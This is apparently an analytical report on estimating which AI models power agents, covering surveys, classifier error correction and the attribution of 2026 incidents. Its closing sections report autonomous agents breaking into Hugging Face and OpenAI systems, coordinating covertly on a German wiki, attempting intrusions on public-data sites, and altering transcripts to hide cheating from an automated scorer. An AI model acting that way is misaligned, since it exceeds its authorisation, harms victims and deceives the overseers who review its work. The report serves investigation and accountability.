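A survey of companies usually counts a firm with one agent the same as a bank with ten thousand. It may also count something other than models. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for building agents. OpenAI's came first with 33%, followed by Google's with 24% and Anthropic's with 11%. But a platform is closer to a harness than to a model. Google also sells access to Anthropic's Claude, so a company that builds its agents on Google's platform may run them on Claude.

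Survey answers go out of date quickly. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents to VentureBeat's October 2026 survey said their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past 12 months. The share of agents that changed models could be lower, because a company with dozens of systems may have changed only one. Of the companies that made a swap, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, so some companies will be partway between two models when they are surveyed. Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and o3, which were named in Pan and colleagues' interviews, have all had successors since.

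### An investor's survey of model providers

The best-known figures on which models companies pay for come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns part of Anthropic. Menlo Ventures' latest annual report, *2026* (2026), published on 3 November, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of companies' spending on model APIs, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

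The polling company Morning Consult ran the survey behind the report from 8 to 26 September 2026. It questioned nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026) reports that the respondents were together responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending.

Menlo is open about its interest in Anthropic. The previous edition, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), puts an asterisk next to Anthropic's name and explains at the end that it marks a Menlo investment. The web page for the 2026 edition has a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing. Still, Menlo gains if customers and investors believe that Anthropic is ahead, and the survey leaves room for judgement.

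Menlo's 2025 calculation of the shares relied on judgement about how to weight the answers. Respondents estimated how much of their AI work used each model. Menlo weighted each answer by the scale of the company's application, then compared the results with published financial figures where it could. The same answers can produce very different shares depending on the weights. Suppose nine small companies do 20% of their work with model A, and one large company does 80%. If all ten count equally, A's share is 26%. If the large company counts 11 times as much as each small one, A's share is 53%. The 2025 methodology section describes the weighting in one sentence and gives no values, so an outsider can't repeat the calculation.

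Another investor's survey, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI ahead instead, with about 56% of spending. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out that a16z is an investor in OpenAI, so each firm found that a company it had invested in was ahead.

Both results could be honest, despite appearances. a16z polled 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, whereas Menlo's 2025 calculation also covered start-ups, which may prefer different models. a16z's survey is also older than Menlo's latest one. A separate panel of about 1,000 companies gave a16z's survey some support by finding similar rates of adoption for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the two investors disagree most about spending.

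The table compares these surveys and includes Menlo's mid-2025 edition, Menlo Ventures (2025). That edition measured usage instead of spending, so Anthropic's rise from 32% to 40% between the two 2025 editions may partly reflect the change of measure.

| Survey | What the percentages measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Production usage | 25% | 32% | 20% |
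| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | Estimated API spending | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Estimated API spending | 31% | 55% | 9% |
| a16z | Spending on models | 56% | Not stated | Not stated |
| The Decoder, on the same a16z survey | Companies using the models in production | 78% | 44% | Not stated |
| Marshall, August 2026 | Companies' main agent platform | 33% | 11% | 24% |

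None of the rows gives a model's share of agents. The last row comes closest but counts platforms, and the others include chatbots and simple automation. In 2025, Tully and colleagues classed only 16% of large companies' AI deployments as true agents, meaning systems in which the model plans, acts and adapts to the results. If agents also accounted for 16% of spending, Claude could run all of them or none of them and Anthropic's overall share could still be 40%. Use of agents has grown a great deal since then. Menlo now attributes 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, another of its investments, to agents, but OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of large companies.

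The 2026 figures for open-weight models are at least consistent with one another. These models handled 19% of tokens but received 4% of spending. Their average price was about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models, and at those prices 19% of tokens would account for about 4% of spending.

The split between open-weight models is harder to interpret. Chinese models received 89% of this spending, including 61% for Kimi alone, while Meta's Llama received 7%. A year earlier, Tully and colleagues had estimated that Chinese models made up roughly 10% of companies' open-weight usage. The share could have changed that quickly, since Kimi improved a lot and Llama did not. But in the same month as Menlo's survey, most of VentureBeat's respondents with open-weight models couldn't say whether any were Chinese. Unless Menlo's respondents were much better informed, some of them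 must have been guessing.

### The AI Agent Index

A researcher can avoid relying on respondents' memories by reading what companies publish about their products. The AI Agent Index covers 30 well-known agents this way. Seven experts filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public information and correspondence with the companies. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and only 23% of the companies had replied.

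Almost all of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The exceptions are mainly Chinese, because only Chinese developers and the leading laboratories run their own models.

This concentration comes partly from how the team chose the agents. They looked for products with public interest and market significance, and ten of the 30 are made by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose products, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, can be expected to run on their own models. The index also gives each product one entry regardless of its size, so "almost all agents" refers to the products on the list, not to agents in use.

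The index is more useful for investigating a particular agent. If a site's classifier recognises a visitor as a certain product, the entry for that product may narrow the model down to one family, or show that users can choose between several. It usually won't say which model version the product was using on the day of the visit.

It also goes out of date quickly. The 2025 edition was still the latest in June 2026, but it leaves out OpenClaw, which by then was one of the most heavily used harnesses.

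### Counting the tools agents use

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, inventories 177,436 tools that people published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools come in packages called MCP servers, each of which typically connects agents to one service, such as a calendar or a web browser. Stein collected 19,388 of these packages from GitHub and the Smithery registry, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify what each tool does.

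To estimate which tools people use, Stein matched 3,854 of the packages to monthly download counts from the two main public libraries of JavaScript and Python software. Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of the published tools but 90% of downloads. Tools that take action, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months.

This is a good way to notice new kinds of agent activity early. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, reports that the number of packages able to make payments increased from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. A financial regulator would want to know about that increase regardless of which models were involved.

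Downloads don't show which model an agent runs on. When someone installs a calendar tool, the request their computer sends to the library doesn't include a model name, and the file is the same whether the agent runs on Claude or Kimi. The person may not have chosen a model yet.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. A company that sets up a new virtual machine for every test may download the same tool hundreds of times, while an agent that calls a tool all day needs only one copy. The counts exclude tools that run on someone else's server. Stein checked for bias with usage data from Smithery, where IT tools accounted for about 80% of uses, so the 90% figure is probably somewhat high.

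Stein found that about 28% of the packages showed signs that an AI agent had helped to write them, and Claude Code accounted for 69% of those. These figures describe the products that helped to build the tools, not the models that now use them. Claude Code's share may be too high, because the study looked for explicit signs such as commit trailers, which Claude Code adds by default.

### Scanning for exposed model servers

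Routers and providers have no record of open-weight models run on private machines, but some owners of those machines accidentally make the models visible. Many people run such models with Ollama, a free program that normally accepts requests only from the same computer. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and anyone who finds the server can then request a list of the models it holds.

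*Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day search for these servers by SentinelLABS security researchers and Censys, a company that scans the internet. The search found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Most were not online for long. The scans found 36% of the hosts only once, while about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted 21,100 hosts on a single day, which is a better guide to how many are online at once. The larger total may count some machines more than once, since home internet addresses can change.

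Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days online. This consistency makes the ranking more robust than those from the company surveys, but it covers only exposed Ollama servers, which excludes closed models. Most of the models were small enough to run on ordinary hardware, and a model that runs on its owner's computer adds nothing to API spending. This helps explain why Llama comes first here but has only 7% of open-weight spending in Menlo's survey.

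More than 48% of the hosts advertised support for tool calls. SentinelLABS reads too much into this when it takes it as a sign that the hosts are connected to other software, because the entry only describes what a model can do. A server would advertise the same support if its owner used the model only to chat, or had downloaded it and forgotten about it. To run an agent, the model also needs a harness, which may be on another computer and doesn't appear in the scan.

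Even if an agent uses one of these servers, the list may not show which model it runs on, because the average host held four models by late 2025. The scan also misses every agent whose owner left Ollama on its default setting, and those owners may well choose different models from owners who exposed their servers. To confirm that an agent was using a server, an investigator would need to see requests that return the results of earlier tool calls to the model.

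## Correcting estimates of each model's share

Published figures on which models agents use seem to contradict one another. Chinese models handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter, yet US companies report spending very little on them, and nearly all the best-known agent products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Some of these figures seem to conflict only because they are shares of different things. Other conflicts come from classifiers that mislabel models, or from activity that a source doesn't record.

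### One population, four shares

Suppose 1,000 agents run for a day on four models. Model A runs personal assistants that wake up a few times a day. Model B runs monitoring bots that send many short requests. Model C is cheap and runs long coding sessions. Model D is expensive and does difficult work for a few companies.

| Model | Agents | Requests | Tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 (60%) | 12,000 (12%) | 6 million (3%) | $8 (4%) |
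| B | 250 (25%) | 60,000 (60%) | 24 million (12%) | $12 (6%) |
| C | 100 (10%) | 20,000 (20%) | 120 million (60%) | $30 (15%) |
| D | 50 (5%) | 8,000 (8%) | 50 million (25%) | $150 (75%) |

Model A runs far more agents than any other model, but each of the four models ranks first on one measure. Model D can correctly be said to have 75% or 5% of the market here, depending on the measure.

The best denominator depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how many agents a flaw in model A would affect should count agents. A website owner who wants to know which models the site's visitors run on should count visits, which none of the four columns measures.

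Real figures differ as much as these invented ones. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three estimates of the share of organisations that use AI: nearly 90% in a McKinsey survey of managers around the world, 55.9% among US customers of the payments company Ramp, and 19.8% in a representative survey by the US Census Bureau. Benaich warns against averaging them because they cover different populations and count different things as use.

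Shares can also add up to more than 100%, because a customer can pay more than one company. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI in October 2026. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of all the customers paid both companies.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Suppose a website's classifier labels 100 of 1,000 agent sessions as model A. In tests, it caught 90% of model A's sessions (the detection rate) and wrongly labelled 5% of other sessions as A (the false-positive rate). Given those rates, 10% is much too high an estimate of A's share.

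If A's true share is π, the fraction of sessions labelled A should be:

0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.05 + 0.85π

Setting this equal to 0.10 and solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

corrected share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here the correction gives (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%, which means about 59 sessions actually ran on A. The classifier correctly labeled 53 of them as A and mislabeled 47 other sessions as A.

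If the two error rates are known exactly, the only uncertainty comes from sampling only 1,000 sessions. The standard error of the observed share is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. Dividing by 0.85 gives a standard error of 1.12 points for the corrected share. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the corrected share, from about 3.7% to 8.1%.

In practice the error rates are estimates too. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) splits the variance of the corrected share into parts from the main sample, the test of the detection rate and the test of the false-positive rate. If the classifier's developer measured the rates on 100 sessions by A and 200 by other models, the interval widens to 1.9–9.9%.

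Nearly 70% of that variance comes from the false-positive rate, because most sessions aren't by A and a small error in the rate affects all of them. Testing the classifier on 2,000 sessions by other models, instead of 200, would narrow the interval to between 3.4% and 8.3%. Labelling ten times as many visits to the website would narrow it less, to between 2.4% and 9.3%.

*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) gives the uncorrected share of positive tests in a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara, California, as 1.5%, with an interval of 1.11% to 1.97%. Including the test's uncertain error rates widened the interval to between 0.20% and 3.50%.

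The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 sessions are independent. If they came from 50 operators who each ran 20 sessions on a single model, the interval would run from zero to about 13%, even with known error rates. One solution is to resample operators, keeping each operator's sessions together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method, with papers as the groups, to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. It resampled its 82 papers 10,000 times, kept all the pairs of points from each paper together, varied the classifier's error rates each time and looked at the spread of the results.

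A correction can be small even when the classifier makes many mistakes. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions for agents. In a labelled sample, the classifier missed 17.5% of the flawed skills and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the sound ones. Correcting for these mistakes only moved the estimated share of flawed skills from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the two nearly cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel out if flaws were much rarer.

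### Impossible and uninformative answers

If the classifier had labelled only 30 of the 1,000 sessions as A, the formula would give (0.03 − 0.05) / 0.85, or −2.4%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the observed share is below the false-positive rate. A clearly negative result is a warning that rounding up to zero would hide. With 1,000 sessions and a true false-positive rate of 5%, chance would rarely produce as few as 30 A labels, so 5% is probably the wrong rate for these visitors.

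The formula fails if the detection rate equals the false-positive rate, because it then divides by zero. Such a classifier is as likely to give the label A to other models as to A, so its output contains no information about A's share.

A model can also have a substantial share even when a weak classifier finds none of its sessions. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automatic check on deployed agents that caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns, and found that a measured rate near zero is weak evidence of the true rate. Suppose a classifier catches 20% of model A's sessions, never labels another model's session as A, and labels none of 50 sessions as A. A's share could still be as high as 29%, because at that share the classifier would miss all of A's sessions about 5% of the time.

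### Several models at once

With more than two models, the analyst needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to each model. Here is one for three invented models, of which A and B are related:

| True model | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| B | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Suppose the classifier labels 45.5% of sessions as A, 24% as B and 30.5% as C. Each percentage is a sum of contributions from all three models, which gives three equations. The one for C is:

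0.05a + 0.05b + 0.90c = 0.305

Because a + b + c = 1, this simplifies to 0.05 + 0.85c = 0.305, so C's true share is 30%. Substituting that into the equation for A gives 50% for A, which leaves 20% for B. The raw labels understated A's share and overstated B's. With dozens of models, a computer can solve the equations by inverting the matrix.

Inversion becomes unstable when the classifier can hardly tell two models apart. Suppose A and B are the only candidates, and the classifier labels 55% of A's sessions and 45% of B's sessions as A. If A's true share is a, the fraction labelled A is 0.45 + 0.10a. Solving for a means dividing by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed fraction becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. If the classifier labels half of 1,000 sessions as A, the estimate for A is 50%, but the interval runs from 19% to 81%. If it labels 44% as A, the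 estimate is −10%.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists several remedies, such as clipping the results or searching only for shares that lie between zero and one and add up to one. These remedies guarantee possible shares, but they can't help distinguish two models that look alike. Clipping A's −10% to zero would suggest that B runs every session, when A could still run up to about 21% of them. It is more honest to report one combined share for A and B, which stays accurate however badly the classifier confuses them with each other.

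The correction is still usually worth making when a population has changed. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) estimated the shares of positive, neutral and negative tweets. The error of the corrected methods stayed fairly stable as the true shares moved away from those in the training data, but some of these methods produced many outliers.

### When laboratory error rates don't hold

All these corrections assume that only the models' shares have changed since the classifier was tested, and that it still catches 90% of A's sessions and mislabels 5% of the rest. Statisticians call this kind of change label shift or prior probability shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that most evaluations of the methods have created this kind of change. A good result in such an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a method will work when the agents' behaviour changes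 too.

Agents' behaviour changes often. The browser-action classifier in *Known By Their Actions* worked well in one harness but did no better than guessing on the same models in another. A smaller change in accuracy can also ruin an estimate. In the example with 100 labels among 1,000 sessions, a false-positive rate of 2% would put A's share at 9.1%, while a rate of 9% would put it at 1.2%. The 100 labels alone are not enough to tell which rate is right.

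An unlisted model is a worse problem because the confusion matrix has no row for it. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of their training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. If Grok had written 10% of the texts in a population, this error would have added about 8 percentage points to ChatGPT's estimated share, and no correction based on the listed models could have removed them.

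The best check is a labelled sample from the field. The analyst picks sessions at random from the population of interest and finds out which model ran each one, for example from logs that operators agree to share. It is efficient to sample the two groups separately. Suppose the analyst checks 50 of the 100 sessions labelled A and finds that 30 really were A, then checks 200 of the other 900 and finds that 2 were A. The estimate is:

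0.10 × 30/50 + 0.90 × 2/200 = 6.9%

This method doesn't need laboratory error rates, and it counts unlisted models correctly because their names are in the logs. However, the estimate depends heavily on the group without the label. If A had run 6 of those 200 sessions instead of 2, the estimate would have been 8.7%.

Logs for a random sample of agents are hard to get because operators can refuse to share them. Those who agree may use different models and harnesses from those who refuse, and attackers will certainly refuse. Researchers can therefore use volunteers' logs to find that the laboratory error rates are wrong, but not to confirm that the rates are right for other operators' agents.

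### Activity that a source can't see

Even a perfect classifier can count only the agents in its data. Suppose a source covers 20% of all activity, and model A accounts for half of that 20%. A's overall share could be anywhere from 10%, if it has none of the remaining 80%, to 90%, if it has all of it.

A model's lowest possible share is the coverage multiplied by its observed share, and its highest is that figure plus the hidden fraction, so the gap between them always equals the hidden fraction. Collecting more data from the same source makes the observed share of 50% more precise but leaves the gap at 80 points.

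Only outside knowledge can narrow the range:

- A second source. If one that doesn't overlap with the first covers another 30% of activity and finds a 40% share, A has at least 22% of the total and at most 72%. The analyst has to check for overlap, because a request that goes through a router also appears in the provider's own records.
- A direction. If A is cheap and the source's customers care unusually about price, A's share is probably lower elsewhere, which gives a range of 10% to 50%. One test is to find customers who use both the router and direct contracts and compare their choice of models in each.
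- Limits on the hidden share. If A has between 25% and 60% of the hidden activity, it has between 30% and 58% of the total. Bills from a random sample of companies outside the source could support such limits.

Assuming the hidden part matches the visible part gives a single figure of 50%, but this is the strongest assumption of all. It fits small models on OpenRouter poorly because people often run them on their own machines.

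OpenRouter covers only a small share of AI model use. It handled 210 trillion tokens in a week of November 2026. Google's own model APIs were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 320 trillion a week, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). China alone used more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June, or more than 3,500 trillion a week, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

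If Chinese use hasn't fallen since June, OpenRouter handles at most about 5.5% of all tokens, and probably much less, because the totals behind this estimate leave out OpenAI's and Anthropic's own APIs. At 5.5% coverage, a 53% share on OpenRouter is consistent with anything from 3% to 97% of all tokens. The totals also include chatbots, so OpenRouter's coverage of agents could be higher or lower.

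### Which published shares really disagree

The largest gap is between the router's figures and the surveys'. Chinese models had at least 53% of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, while Menlo Ventures estimated that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 4% of companies' API spending. Price explains much of the gap. 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026) cites a Chinese research institute's report that puts the average price of Chinese models at 13.46 yuan and that of typical foreign models at about 117.8 yuan on the same scale. At those prices, 53% of the tokens would account for about 11% of spending.

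The same thing happens within OpenRouter. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) multiplied each developer's tokens in spring 2026 by its average price. Anthropic came fourth by tokens, with 12.3%, and first by spending, with 45.8%. The spending figure is only an estimate from list prices, but it is far closer to the survey results than the token figure.

Price doesn't explain the whole difference between Menlo's and OpenRouter's estimates, because Menlo also put open-weight models at only 19% of companies' tokens. Menlo's token share and OpenRouter's can both be right because they describe different customers, but neither covers all agents.

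*The 2025 AI Agent Index* counts products, not how much people use them, so it doesn't contradict OpenRouter's ranking. If one harness outside the index sent trillions of tokens to DeepSeek, that would change the ranking without affecting the index's findings.

Menlo's figures and Ramp's differ for a similar reason. Menlo estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of spending and OpenAI 31%. The shares of Ramp's customers that pay each company are much closer together. Ramp counts every paying company equally, but Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from businesses.

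Estimates of how much AI use comes from agents also appear to conflict, though less obviously. Menlo attributes 80% of OpenRouter's tokens to agents. But Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use stays level from Monday to Friday and drops sharply at weekends, and took this as a sign that people still direct most of it. These findings could both be true, because a programmer who starts a coding agent on a weekday and checks its work is still directing it. The weekly pattern is also imperfect evidence of human direction, since an unsupervised agent that processes invoices will have little to do on a Sunday if the invoices arrive on weekdays. Checking whether OpenRouter's agent traffic also falls at weekends would help to show whether the two sources differ in how they define agent use or in which customers they cover.

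The two investors' surveys come closest to a real disagreement. The a16z survey, published in January 2026, found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Tully and colleagues surveyed 495 US decision-makers in November 2025 and put OpenAI's share of API spending at 27%. The kind of spending and the period are nearly the same, so neither price nor timing can explain much of the gap.

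The two estimates of OpenAI's share might differ because they cover different companies. a16z left out AI coding start-ups, which tend to spend heavily on Claude, and its respondents weren't a random sample. But this can explain the whole gap only if large companies account for less than half of all spending on models. If large companies gave OpenAI 56% of their spending and other companies gave it nothing, large companies would have to account for 48% of the total for OpenAI's overall share to be 27%. Since other companies do buy from OpenAI, the large companies' portion would have to be even smaller. If it is well over half, at least one of the estimates is wrong, unless they use different definitions of spending on models. OpenAI could test this by breaking down its API revenue by size of customer.

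## Naming the model behind an incident

A model's corrected share can be accurate even when nearly half of the classifier's labels for that model are wrong, because the correction subtracts the expected errors from the total. Someone investigating a single incident can't make this correction, since they have only one session's label, which may be wrong.

### From a label to a probability

In the earlier example, model A runs 5.9% of a website's agent sessions, and the classifier labels 90% of A's sessions and 5% of the others as A. Suppose an agent posted abuse in one of the sessions labelled A, and the site's owner wants to know whether A ran that session.

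Before anyone looks at the label, the odds that A ran the session are 1 to 16 (5.9% against 94.1%). The likelihood ratio is 18, because A's sessions get this label 18 times as often as other sessions do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/16 × 18 = 1.125

Odds of 1.125 to 1 are a probability of about 53%. The probability is this low despite a likelihood ratio of 18 because other models run 16 times as many sessions as A.

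The starting odds should also fit the incident. The 5.9% describes all visits to the site, and abusive visits may involve a different mix of models. If A's sessions are a third as likely as others to post abuse because A refuses such tasks more often, the starting odds are 1 to 48 and the probability that A was behind the incident falls to 27%. Investigators will rarely know these rates, but they can calculate how much the starting odds would have to change to overturn their conclusion.

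A second test can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. The table shows the results of running two such tests on 1,000 sessions. Each test correctly identifies 90% of A's sessions and mislabels 5% of the others as A's.

| Evidence | Sessions by A | Sessions by other models | Chance that A ran one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 941 | 5.9% |
| First test says A | 53 | 47 | 53% |
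| An independent second test also says A | 48 | 2 | 95% |
| A second test that depends on the same harness also says A | 50 | 38 | 57% |

In the last row, both tests rely on habits that the harness influences, such as pauses between clicks and the amount of scrolling. One popular harness makes other models look like A on both measures. The second test therefore repeats 80% of the first test's false labels, instead of 5%, and confirms 95% of its correct ones. Its likelihood ratio is only 95/80, or about 1.2, so it adds almost no evidence that the model is A.

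This is a realistic worry, because Lugoloobi and colleagues' browser-action classifier did no better than chance after a change of harness, and a second classifier trained on the same sessions would probably have failed too. Combining two tests therefore requires measuring the second test's error rates on sessions that the first has already labelled A.

If an independent second test doesn't give the session the label A, the chance that A ran it drops from 53% to about 11%.

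In the best-documented incidents of 2026, investigators identified the model from records, without any such calculation. The cases differ mainly in who held the records.

### Files the attacker left exposed

In July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacking campaign by a Chinese-speaking attacker. The attacker's agent had started a file server in the wrong directory, which exposed session logs, configuration files and much else. The logs showed that the agent used the Hermes Agent harness and ran on DeepSeek.

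The configuration files alone would have been much less useful, because they listed models from seven families:

| Tool | Configured models | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | DeepSeek | Session logs of autonomous attack attempts |
| Claude Code | Opus, through a third-party proxy | Ten log entries, all connection tests, model checks or an installation request |
| Codex | GPT-5.4, through the same proxy service | No chat logs, but the attacker had given it full access to folders of attack code |
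| Qwen Code | GLM-5, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Two sessions |

The Codex row shows that an operator's files can be incomplete. The attacker had limited what Codex stored, so Unit 42 couldn't verify whether Codex had helped. OpenAI supplied some of the missing information, telling Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

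The names in the Opus and GPT-5.4 rows are also only declared names, because both tools reached their models through a proxy that may have supplied a different model, as some shadow APIs do. The identification of DeepSeek is better supported because the agent contacted DeepSeek's own API. Unit 42 names only the model family, but DeepSeek's logs could presumably show the version.

### The Hugging Face break-in

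The victim of an attack may have detailed records and still be unable to name the model. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company's own AI agents used to reconstruct the timeline and list the stolen credentials. But the company wrote, "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents".

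The main model was an unreleased OpenAI prototype, which matched neither of the possibilities Hugging Face had considered: a commercial model whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed, or an open-weight model without restrictions. Because the prototype was unreleased, no outsider could have had samples of its behaviour to compare with the log, and a closed-set classifier would have had to name the wrong model.

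OpenAI's technical report sets out how the two companies discovered the link:

- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Nothing yet connected this to Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. It also reported that the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account had appeared in its investigation.
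- On 21 July, OpenAI made the connection public.

OpenAI therefore recognised its own agents only by comparing its records with the victim's. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on a conference talk by OpenAI, but dates the first contact to 16 July. Neither account makes clear whether Hugging Face had already recognised the server name as OpenAI's.

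The matching credentials weren't conclusive on their own, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI reported only that the match made a shared incident possible. The server name and the storage account made a shared incident much more likely, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use either.

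Once OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, it could look up which model had taken each step. The prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, carried out the main series of intrusions. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had smaller parts; one used a credential from the agents' shared message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. A third model, also unreleased, broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July using material that earlier agents had left behind.

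"An OpenAI model did it" is true of all three, but an accurate account needs a model's name for each action.

### Checking the developer's logs

OpenAI's account depends on its own records, so the company invited outsiders to examine some of them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

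METR's report also shows how a developer's logs can fall short. The data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. Agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them and disqualify agents that had cheated. The transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

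The alterations METR describes were small and disguised what agents had done, not which models the agents ran on. They are therefore more reason to doubt the sequence of events than the names of the models.

METR's independence was also limited. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits for its experiments. It did not aim to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report, so OpenAI's own account is still the main evidence for which actions the prototype took and which GPT-5.6 Sol took.

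### Linking one incident to another

In September 2026, outside researchers traced several more incidents to OpenAI without access to its logs. The first involved DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that agents had used as a message board for around six weeks, according to TechSpot.

Three clues pointed to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as OpenAIResearcher, and that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* adds that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses.

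The names are weak evidence, because anyone can register an account called OpenAIResearcher. The link to Azure is also weak, because Azure has many other customers. The sudden halt is harder to explain as a coincidence, although a prankster who noticed the visitors might also have stopped. Together the clues made a reasonable case that the agents were OpenAI's, and the company later confirmed this. But none of the clues showed which OpenAI models the agents ran on.

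Researchers can compare new cases with a confirmed one. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that an online group he belongs to has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Such searches find only agents that resemble the known ones. People could copy the names and phrases once they were public, so posts from before the first news reports are better evidence than later ones.

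*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines tens of thousands of requests to a service that scans web addresses for threats. The researchers found attempts to hack three providers of public data. They tied two of these attempts, against Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to the DseWiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched. Thousands of the requests used one distinctive technique, and the number of these requests collapsed on the same day as activity on the wiki.

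The team didn't attribute the third attempt, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, to those agents. Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, notes that it resembled the other two in some ways but that its origin remains unclear. That caution seems right, because basic hacking methods are common knowledge and agents from different companies may well use the same ones.

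Each new link also adds some doubt. If researchers are 90% sure that incident C involved the same agents as B, 90% sure that B involved the same agents as A, and 90% sure who was behind A, they should be only about 73% sure who was behind C, assuming that the three judgements are independent and that no other route leads to the same culprit. The wording of later reports reflects this doubt. In a follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) write that rogue agents "appear to have used" aggressive techniques.

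Public data can also be incomplete. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours studying the same activity from public sources for *Rogue Agents Investigation*. Some of the agents' tactics had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the team couldn't rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data. OpenAI could check its own logs, but it expected its review to take months.

### Operators known better than their models

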